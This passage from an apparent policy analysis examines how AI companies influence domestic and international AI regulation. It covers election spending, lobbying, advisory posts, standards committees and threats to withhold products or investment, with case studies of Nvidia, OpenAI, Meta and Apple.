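The networks fought directly over one seat, New York's 12th District. Alex Bores, who had co-written New York State's AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination there. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an ally.

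Both sides did well in other primaries. At one stage, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries had taken place had won, according to CNBC, and Public First Action's only loss had been with Bores. Such records are weak evidence of influence if a group picks candidates who would have won anyway. Molly White, who tracks political money from the AI and cryptocurrency industries, calculated in *Election results* that the two industries' super PACs got the result they wanted in primaries for 80 of 88 seats. But 28 per cent of the money went to the losing side, because they had spent heavily on a few contests and lost some of the most expensive.

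The side that AI and cryptocurrency money supported did worse in the general election, losing nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. The super PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). These totals combine both industries, so they cannot show how AI money performed by itself. But the candidate who received Leading the Future's largest support in a competitive race also lost. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

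OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The defeats partly support that view. Advertising could not make voters like an unpopular industry, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the groups changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. But Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than anyone's view of AI. It is also unknown how Graham would have done without the $4.8 million.

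Money can also work as a threat. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill or speak up for a treaty. That legislator would never become a target, and no record of spending or votes would show the decision. The network still had just over $20 million after the election.

### How researchers test for influence

A company has influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers look for indirect evidence, mostly in three ways.

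The simplest is to compare what a company asked for with the final text, which political scientists call measuring preference attainment. A researcher collects the company's submissions, finds the point it asked for on each issue, and checks how far the text moved towards it. Take a draft agreement that requires 90 days of outside testing before a developer can release a model. A developer asks for 30 days and the final text says 60. The score is

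(90 − 60) / (90 − 30) = 0.5

so the text moved half of the way. The method needs public drafts and public submissions, and it suits the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI better than secret talks between governments. It can cover hundreds of clauses, and a low score across all of them is evidence that a company did not dominate the outcome.

A high score is weaker evidence of influence, because another government may have insisted on 60 days for its own reasons. The score can also understate influence. The developer may have asked for 30 days because it hoped for 60, in which case it got everything it wanted and the score should be 1. And if the negotiators had already cut the period from 120 days to 90 to avoid a fight, as Buzard's model predicts, the score misses that concession because it was made before the first draft.

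Process tracing uses documents and interviews to examine one decision in detail. Researchers first work out what evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true. If lobbying changed officials' minds about the testing period, papers from before the meetings should show that they preferred 90 days, and later papers should contain the company's reasons or wording. If officials had always preferred 60 days, the early papers should show that, so a dated memo can settle the question when a score can't.

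Governments keep many of those papers secret for years, so researchers have to rely on interviews with lobbyists, who have a motive to exaggerate their success to clients, and officials, who have a motive to deny that anyone swayed them. The CBS News report on Teter has the same limits. Its sources said he spoke several times a day to senior officials, including the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. That shows remarkable access, but Lutnick could have been taking instruction, gathering information or planning with an ally. Even a convincing account of one decision may be of little use in explaining the next.

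The remaining method compares similar decisions with and without lobbying. Suppose the Commerce Department reviews 20 export rules and companies lobby on ten of them. The department relaxes seven of those ten and four of the others. The difference of three is a first estimate of what lobbying achieved. But companies choose where to lobby, which can bias the estimate. The true effect is smaller if they picked rules that officials already wanted to relax, and larger if they concentrated on the hardest cases.

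To isolate the effect of access, economists look for events that change a company's access for unrelated reasons. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, followed lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent. Their skills had not suddenly changed, so clients must have been paying for the connection. This is good evidence that access is worth money, though not that the clients got the policies they wanted.

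It is hard to compare agreements that large companies lobbied on with ones they did not, because governments have concluded few AI agreements and large companies lobbied on nearly all of them. A researcher would do better to compare clauses within one agreement, or the same clause in two countries, and then trace how the differences arose.

### Nvidia's small budget and large gains

Spending is a poor measure of influence, though it is the easiest thing to count and journalists often use it. In 2025, for example, Nvidia spent $4.97 million on lobbying, less than a fifth of the $26.29 million that *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports for Meta. Yet the US government approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in December lawmakers kept the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer their most powerful AI chips to American customers before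 selling them in China. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called the outcome a "massive lobbying win". Nvidia's spending had fallen that quarter, from $1.9 million to $1.4 million.

The measure would have stopped American negotiators from promising China prompt delivery of advanced chips. Because it did not pass, agreements that exchange chip sales for Chinese concessions stayed in the American win-set.

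Lobbying budgets can be out of proportion to results for two reasons. First, a phone call from a chief executive to the president costs almost nothing, and no filing gives it a dollar value. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) lists White House visits and flattery alongside record spending as the industry's methods. Second, companies spend more when they are in trouble. Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's models. Simply comparing budgets with outcomes could therefore suggest that lobbying harms the companies that pay for it.

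Another possible explanation for Nvidia's gains is that officials already agreed with it. The Trump administration had its own reasons to allow the sales. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes some former officials' concern that the government was trading national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue. It also raises the question of whether the government may lawfully take a share of the proceeds from licensed chips. An administration that wanted a trade deal and a share of the money might have approved H20 sales even if Nvidia had employed no lobbyists.

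The two explanations can both be partly right. Officials who leaned towards sales may have needed arguments, figures or political cover, and Nvidia could supply these cheaply because those officials already shared its aim. That would also explain the small budget, since Nvidia would have had to change only officials' beliefs about a sale, without raising w, the weight they put on companies' losses.

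Dated evidence of what officials wanted before they heard from the company could separate these possibilities, as could decisions on which the two sides disagreed. One possible example is the November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips, which tightened controls on Chinese customers despite the industry's long campaign to loosen them. The rule suggests that Nvidia's influence depends on having allies in the right department. The Treasury and the National Security Council, which directed the rule, were evidently not allies on this point. But a single defeat cannot show how much stricter the rule would have been without lobbying.

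## Advisory posts, technical expertise and places in delegations

Officials who license chip sales have to know what a chip can do before they can decide who should have it, so they would need Nvidia's help even if the company employed no lobbyists. Developers know the most about how their models behave, and cloud providers about what it costs to run them. Much of this knowledge is secret, and governments can rarely reproduce it because they do not own the models or enough computing power to study them.

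Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies turn to the industries they regulate for guidance partly because they lack expertise and resources. Dickinson expects the resulting rules to favour large technology firms, and would rather leave most harms to general laws on fraud, contracts and injury. This would do little to help negotiators, because a domestic court cannot check whether a developer abroad is keeping to a limit on AI training.

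### How dependence shapes a negotiating position

A company can keep a measure out of an agreement just by answering a technical question, without asking for anything. Suppose negotiators want to verify a training limit by having AI chips report their location, and they ask a chipmaker whether chips already in use could do this. If the chipmaker says it would take new hardware and three years of work, the negotiators will probably drop the idea, whether or not the answer is right. If legislators also believe the answer, the win-set narrows, because they would now reject any agreement that relied on tracking chips. If only the negotiators believe it, such an agreement is still in the win-set, but nobody proposes it.

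Companies also affect which risks a government can measure. Early in President Trump's second term, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began working informally with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CyberScoop, CAISI tested their models for hacking skills and for whether they could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons. Governments can write a threshold on such a test into an agreement much more easily than they can include a harm that nobody has agreed how to measure, such as gradual damage to the job market.

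Finally, a company may write the draft that negotiators start from. In 2026 the White House reached an Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. If another country then asked the United States for a common safety test, American negotiators would probably offer that body's test first, and anyone who wanted a stricter one would have to argue for each change.

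Information from one company can also affect how a government treats another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the contact when Amazon raised concerns about safety at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Amazon had conflicting interests, since it both invested in Anthropic and competed with it. Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but he has spoken for the United States on its AI talks with China and stood beside the president at a G7 press conference.

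### Interviews about regulatory capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of these channels in American AI policy. It is based on 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose models.

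Each expert saw a table of ways in which companies might influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer discussion towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings, and lobby through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or supply computing power, which affects what academics study | 10 |
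| Information management | Withhold some facts and publicise others | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor articles, co-host events and build ties with journalists | 7 |

Only four experts thought donations and gifts were important at the time. Most channels in the table work by changing what officials know or believe. One former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics. Another expert said companies regularly tell policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States can win an "AI arms race" with China. An official who accepts that argument will see even a limit that binds both countries as a concession.

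Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Few worried about the classic form, in which large companies obtain strict rules to keep out small competitors. Most did not think capture had already happened in the United States.

The figures show how many experts named a channel, not how much it changed policy, and the table they saw may have prompted some answers. The sample was not random, and the study left out influence that benefits the public. The interviews took place before Trump returned to office and brought technology investors into the White House.

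Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They searched news articles about large international AI events and found 27 patterns of corporate capture, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can show that companies use a method, but they seldom show whether officials would have decided differently without it. Journalists are also more likely to write about suspicious meetings than routine ones.

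### The evidence companies give regulators in writing

US agencies planning a rule usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used such comments to test whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information on AI from ten agencies. They then removed comments shorter than two pages, duplicates from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664.

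The researchers used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. They tested it against documents they had labelled by hand, and it scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, where 1 is perfect. They then used regression to compare different kinds of commenter, controlling for comment length.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of that length cited between nine and ten. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, which suggests that companies leave legal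 arguments to their associations.

The researchers found no reliable difference in how often businesses and other organisations cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so more. Just 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. Among businesses' self-citations, 64 per cent were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

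Tran and colleagues find little evidence that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through superior information. But a count of citations misses information that only companies have, such as a compliance cost that a developer might state without citing anything or a test result it might reveal in a private meeting. The study also did not measure how comments affected the final rules. It cites Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment.

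Diplomats often negotiate without any such consultation. If companies have an information advantage in international talks, they are more likely to use it through personal contact, and some companies hold formal positions that give them this contact.

### Advisers and advisory councils

On 25 March 2026, Trump appointed the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (The White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, 2026). R&D World counted seven chief executives or co-founders of technology companies among them, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. The only academic was the physicist John Martinis. Trump left out Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman (Goldman, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, 2026).

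The choice of members matters because companies disagree about chip exports. The heads of two chipmakers that want to export had seats on the council, while Anthropic, which has reasons to want its Chinese rivals to have fewer chips, had none. A president who asked the council about a deal on chip sales would hear from experts who stood to profit from it. Still, the council only advises, and both chief executives could reach the president without it.

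David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was one of the council's two chairs. In September 2025 he urged senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, the bill on chip exports, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). The bill's defeat that December was a win for Nvidia, but the administration already favoured exports, so it is hard to tell what difference Sacks made.

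Michigan Public (2025) reported that Sacks had sold some holdings, but that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. An adviser's outlook may matter as much as his investments. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks described fears about AI as "becoming a panic". A government that agrees with him will expect little harm if safety talks fail, so it will accept fewer agreements.

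*Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump chose Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group that coordinates the government's dealings with AI. Clayton came from government rather than an investment firm. But companies had access from the beginning, since Trump had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before he announced the group.

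### Staff moves, presidential trips and standards committees

People who move between companies and government take knowledge and contacts with them. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, before Burns started. The department gave no detailed reason. Burns would have brought direct experience of frontier models, but might have faced doubts about his independence whenever the centre tested a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

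Officials also move to companies. An expert in Wei and colleagues' study described how a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. In Europe, the former French minister Cédric O co-founded the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for looser rules in the EU's AI Act. Founders with such ties may be able to learn what their government plans to propose without holding an advisory post.

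Executives sometimes accompany leaders abroad. Huang, Altman and Musk attended events in Riyadh during Trump's visit to Saudi Arabia in May 2025. That November, Musk's company xAI announced a data centre there with Humain, a Saudi-backed AI company, using Nvidia chips. The announcement also named xAI's new general counsel, James Burnham, who had been Musk's lead lawyer at the Department of Government Efficiency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's xAI Taps Former Top DOGE Lawyer as General Counsel* (2025).

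An executive on such a trip can immediately tell negotiators how many chips a company could deliver, and can promise an investment that makes a deal more attractive to the host. The executive also learns what each government wants, information that competitors and civil society groups miss if they are not there. The presence of executives does not prove that they changed the terms of an agreement, since leaders may bring them mainly to announce deals their companies have already made.

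Technical standards committees get less attention but may have more lasting effects. A treaty might require "adequate testing" and leave engineers at a body such as the International Organization for Standardization to define the term. Members' employers usually pay for their time, so large companies can afford to send more people and keep them there for years. Some experts in Wei and colleagues' study feared this would produce standards that favour industry, and one suspected companies of deliberately slowing the work.

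Maggi and Ossa's model implies that developers in different countries share an interest in lenient product standards. If they do, their engineers can agree on such standards in a committee, though companies that already test thoroughly may prefer strict ones.

### The case for and against access

Governments have good reasons to give companies access. A chip engineer might know that an existing security component could report a chip's location after a software update, which would save years of design work. Company staff can point out that a proposed test is easy to cheat or that a deadline is impossible to meet. A government that learns this before signing is less likely to promise something it cannot deliver. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable for this reason.

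The objection is that officials may be unable to tell useful advice from self-serving advice. In the earlier example of a training limit, developers who overstated their losses by half lowered the strictest limit their government would accept from 8 to 7. Officials could correct for this exaggeration by cutting every company estimate by a third. But if the developers had reported their losses honestly, the same cut would lead officials to accept limits as strict as 8.7, which is too strict given their priorities.

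Honest developers therefore gain if officials can check their figures. *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* observes that companies that oppose strong regulation still support building government capacity. This gain may be one reason, and they may also prefer capacity building to binding rules.

### Disclosure, recusal and government expertise

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for research, stricter ethics and transparency rules, and earlier access for outside groups. They call these suggestions preliminary, and their experts doubted some of them. Most of the experts did not think disclosure would be enough. One expected publishing lobbyists' meetings with officials to help only slightly, but another thought US laws on lobbying disclosure and foreign agents were effective.

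Sacks's ethics filings did not disclose enough for anyone outside government to work out whether he profited from a decision. They omitted the value of his remaining stakes in AI and cryptocurrency companies and the dates when he sold others, according to *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). A White House spokeswoman said that he had addressed potential conflicts.

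US law generally requires recusal, meaning that officials must stay out of decisions in which they have a financial interest, but the government can grant a waiver if it judges the interest too small to matter. Sacks received waivers for cryptocurrency and AI. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics, called them "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. Sacks was also a special government employee, a status meant for people who work no more than 130 days a year. Such employees face looser ethics rules and may take private pay for time spent on government work, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2025).

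Under strict recusal, an adviser with 400 relevant investments would have to stay out of most AI policy, so the government would have to recruit advisers with fewer investments, and perhaps less experience. One of Wei and colleagues' experts also said that ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest.

A requirement for balanced membership can also prove weak. The order that created Trump's science council requires its members to have "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). The council nevertheless had only one academic.

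In-house expertise is the most direct way to address governments' dependence on companies, because officials who can test a model themselves need not rely on its developer's account. For example, CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave American negotiators a source of information about Chinese capabilities other than DeepSeek's American competitors.

The centre has since become less able to play this role. In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Fall left in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency became acting director, MeriTalk reported. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior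 officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

Moving testers closer to the president may get their findings to negotiators faster. But Congress and foreign governments cannot check findings that the centre does not publish, and may suspect its staff of shaping results to suit the White House. The centre began testing American models through informal cooperation. As long as that cooperation is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the government's position can stop sharing its newest models.

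## Threats to relocate, withhold products or cancel investment

Besides information, companies can withhold products, jobs and data centres. A company makes an exit threat when it warns that it will leave a market altogether, hold back one product there, or build its next data centre or laboratory in another country.

Different threats work against different kinds of rules. A company can avoid a product standard, such as a safety test for chatbots, only by giving up sales in the country that sets it. But it can avoid a process standard, such as a cap on training, by moving abroad, and still sell to customers in the country it left.

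### Structural power

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in every market economy. Officials need growth and jobs to stay in office, but they cannot order companies to invest, so they have to offer conditions that companies like. In a later essay, he compared the market to a prison because reforms that businesses dislike lead to job losses, which act as a punishment even if no business intends one. Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power.

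The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), contrasted leaving an organisation with staying and complaining. People who could leave get more attention when they complain, but those who can leave easily may not bother to complain. Similarly, a company with good sites in several countries may never lobby against a rule it dislikes, so the government learns of the objection only when the investment goes elsewhere.

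A government may make concessions to attract or keep investment even when no company has threatened to withhold it. Suppose a finance ministry reads a draft law on AI training, remembers that three companies are looking for data centre sites, and asks for the strictest clauses to be removed. No company has contacted the ministry, so the change will not appear in any lobbying report. The ministry may also be wrong about the risk, since the companies might have built anyway. Structural power depends on what officials believe about investment as well as on what companies would do.

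The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has described limits to this power. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that businesses do best on issues that voters ignore. Culpepper and Raphael Reinke later compared the British and American bank rescues of 2008. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain, so it could refuse the British government's terms. The large American banks depended on the American market, so the American government could make even the healthy ones accept public money. By the same reasoning, an AI company's hold over a government depends on how well the company could do without that country, and even a very large company's threat may be weak if it needs that market.

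### When a threat is credible

Suppose a market earns a company 100 a year and a new rule would cost it 30 a year. The company would earn 70 by staying and nothing by leaving, so the government can safely ignore a threat to leave. The threat would become credible if complying also reduced the company's earnings elsewhere, for example by forcing a worldwide redesign that cost it another 80 a year in other markets. Staying would then cost the company 110 a year, which is more than the 100 it earns from the market.

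Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected companies to comply with the AI Act rather than leave the EU because of the size of its market. They cited an estimate that the Act's "high-risk" category, which carries the strictest duties, would cover 5 to 15 per cent of the EU's AI market. A company that could not meet those duties could withdraw the affected products from the EU and keep selling the rest there. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would be more likely to leave if compliance made products more expensive or worse and many customers stopped buying them.

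Delaying one feature is much cheaper. If the delay costs the company 5 and changing the feature to comply would cost 8, the company saves 3 by delaying, whatever the government does. If complying would cost only 2, the company loses 3 by delaying, but the delay could still be a sensible gamble if it had more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to the repeal of the whole rule, which costs the company 30. An outsider who does not know the company's costs cannot tell whether the delay reflects a real compliance problem or is a pressure tactic.

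Finally, suppose a planned data centre would be worth 100 to a company at home without the rule, 70 at home with it, and 95 abroad. Under the rule, the company will build abroad, so its threat to do so is credible. To keep the data centre, the government must drop the rule, soften it or offer a subsidy of at least 25. The government's position improves once the data centre is built, because it is hard to move and the company can then make threats only about future ones.

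A company may also blame a rule for a decision it would have made anyway. If the company would move abroad for cheaper electricity even without the rule, a government that dropped the rule would get nothing in return.

### OpenAI and the EU in 2023

The best-known threat to leave a market came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 May 2023. The EU's draft AI Act might have classed models such as GPT-4 as high-risk. Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). The EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, accused him of attempting "blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). Two days after the warning, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*). In The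 Decoder's view (2023), OpenAI had never intended to give up so large a market to Google.

The text changed in OpenAI's favour. The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June omitted earlier wording suggesting that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Instead, it gave providers of "foundation models", powerful models trained on large quantities of data, a shorter list of duties.

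But the threat probably did not cause this. Perrigo (2023) obtained documents showing that OpenAI had made the same argument to EU officials in June 2022 and again in a seven-page paper that September. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties. Parliament's committees had approved the foundation-model category on 11 May, before Altman spoke. Altman told Reuters he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back", so he may have been threatening to leave over a rule he already expected to be dropped.

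Altman's threat could still have affected the later negotiations between Parliament and the member states. SOMO, a Dutch group critical of corporate power, says in *Innovation or irrelevance* that visits by the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft moved the debate from safety to fear of falling behind. France, Germany and Italy later pushed for self-regulation of such models. SOMO does not separate the effect of the threat from that of the other lobbying, or from those governments' wish to help their own developers.

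### Products that Meta and Apple held back

Companies have more often followed through on threats to withhold a product. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next Llama model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, and its main concern was whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' data. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025 with text features only. The EU had not rewritten its privacy law in the meantime. Meta later refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, a milder step because it could keep selling there without signing.

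Apple's dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to competitors. In June 2024 Apple postponed its new AI features in the EU because of "regulatory uncertainties" (DW, *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe*, 2024). The EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, responded that Apple was choosing to launch AI only where it was "not obliged to enable competition", Silicon Republic reported. The features arrived in April 2025 (Stan, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, 2026), and the DMA stayed in force.

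In September 2025 Apple complained in *The Digital Markets Act's impacts on EU users* (2025) that the law was forcing it to make "concerning" changes. The following June it announced that Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, would not be included in that year's iPhone and iPad software in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed regulators for rejecting every solution it had proposed.

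The European Commission disputed Apple's account. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (BNN Bloomberg, *Apple failed to make its AI tool to comply to EU regulations*, 2026). He told reporters that Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption, which would have denied other assistants an equal chance on the iPhone (Associated Press, 2026). According to Lefebvre's *Siri AI en Europe* (2026), the Commission contradicted Apple again in a question-and-answer page published in August.

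Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU but offered it there on Macs and Vision headsets. The Digital Markets Act's duties for operating systems cover iPhones and iPads but not Macs, so Apple held the product back only where the law applied. That is consistent with a real difficulty in complying, but also with an attempt to turn customers against the law.

Neither side had given way by the autumn. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, held talks with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, around the end of June, but Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* reported no settlement. In October Apple announced that it would not sell HomeView, a $299 smart-home controller, in the EU because Siri AI was still unavailable on iPhones there, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026). The delay had begun with one feature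 but was now costing Apple hardware sales, which makes it harder to sustain.

In these public cases, withholding a product did not change the law. They are a biased sample, though, because if officials soften a draft after a private warning, the company has no reason to withhold anything and the threat is never reported.

### Investment pledges and the US–UK technology deal

Governments can also use companies' investments as bargaining chips. In September 2025 the United States and Britain signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, which covered AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear energy. Alongside the deal, American companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and CoreWeave promised a combined £31 billion for AI infrastructure and related technology, according to TechInformed. Microsoft pledged £22 billion of this and Google £5 billion, as TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* reported.

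Washington suspended the deal that December, a move one British official called "hardball negotiating". *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (Smout, 2025) cited American concerns about digital regulation and food standards. US officials also objected to Britain's online safety rules and its digital services tax, which takes 2 per cent of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. The tax raises about £800 million a year, and the British government had just confirmed it would keep it, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*.

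British ministers insisted that digital rules and taxes "will not be negotiated away", as Free Malaysia Today put it in *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). But a day later the same outlet reported that they were eager to resume talks (*UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*, 2025). The investment pledges gave Britain more to lose if talks failed. That could make a trade agreement with a lower digital tax acceptable to Britain, although no company had publicly threatened to cancel anything. Fattahi's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) adds that Britain relies on American cloud providers for computing power and would find it hard to switch.

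In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data centre project in north-east England. It had planned to install 8,000 AI chips there, and perhaps 31,000 eventually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed. Its complaint about regulation was mainly about copyright. A statement like this sounds like a promise but works as an exit threat, because ministers learn from it what would bring the investment back.

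OpenAI had other reasons to pause Stargate UK. It was cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* suggested that wider uncertainties might explain the decision. If money or electricity was the real obstacle, changing Britain's copyright law might not have secured the data centre.

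### The argument from competition with China

A company cannot easily threaten to leave its home country, where it usually has its headquarters and most of its senior staff. Instead, it can warn that limits will let China take the lead in AI or drive talented people abroad. This warning does not depend on the company leaving, so the government cannot test it by waiting to see whether the company goes.

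*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples of the argument that regulation will let foreign competitors get ahead. In advice to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws used the same argument in Congress. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law. Companies also adapt the warning to their audience. In Brussels, trade associations said that the AI Act would leave Europe behind both the United States and China. Chipmakers argue that the sales they lose to export controls go to Chinese competitors.

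Abiri says the argument rests on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that speed makes a country safer. Abiri disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. The gap closed while the United States had few binding federal rules on AI, so light regulation did not protect the lead. A defender of the argument could reply that even a short delay is dangerous when the lead is this small.

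How much a limit would reduce the American lead over China depends on the kind of limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a lead of seven months. A rule requiring two months of testing before release would cut the lead to five months, and it would stay there if developers could work on their next models during the tests and Chinese developers kept their present pace. A limit that slowed American progress by 20 per cent would reduce the lead further each year. After three years, American developers would have made less than 29 months' worth of progress, and the lead would be gone. The warning about China is therefore much stronger against a one-sided limit on the pace of development than against a testing requirement.

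The strength of a threat to relocate also depends on how easily the inputs to AI development can cross borders. Chips are easy to ship, but the US government controls where the best ones go. An American company can build in Malaysia under the exclusion in the November 2026 export rule, but it might lose the exclusion if it also moved its headquarters there. If it moved to China, it would fall under the restrictions on Chinese companies. These controls give the US government a strong answer to any American developer that threatens to leave.

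Data centres have to go where they can get enough electricity at a reasonable price, which limits the number of places a company could credibly move to. When a company chooses a site, differences in power prices may also outweigh the cost of a safety rule.

Countries can gain or lose AI researchers on a large scale. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. About 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China, but only 28 per cent worked there, while 42 per cent worked in the United States. The study does not establish that safety rules cause this movement, which may depend more on salaries, visas and the chance to work with good colleagues.

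Companies can move capital easily until they spend it on buildings. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from large technology companies, predicted that the AI Act would reduce AI investment in Europe by almost 20 per cent, according to SOMO. The parent organisation denies that funding shapes its conclusions. Abiri asserts that investment instead flows towards regulated markets. The forecast is weak evidence because it was made before the Act applied. The tendency of rich countries to have both investors and regulators is also weak evidence for Abiri's claim.

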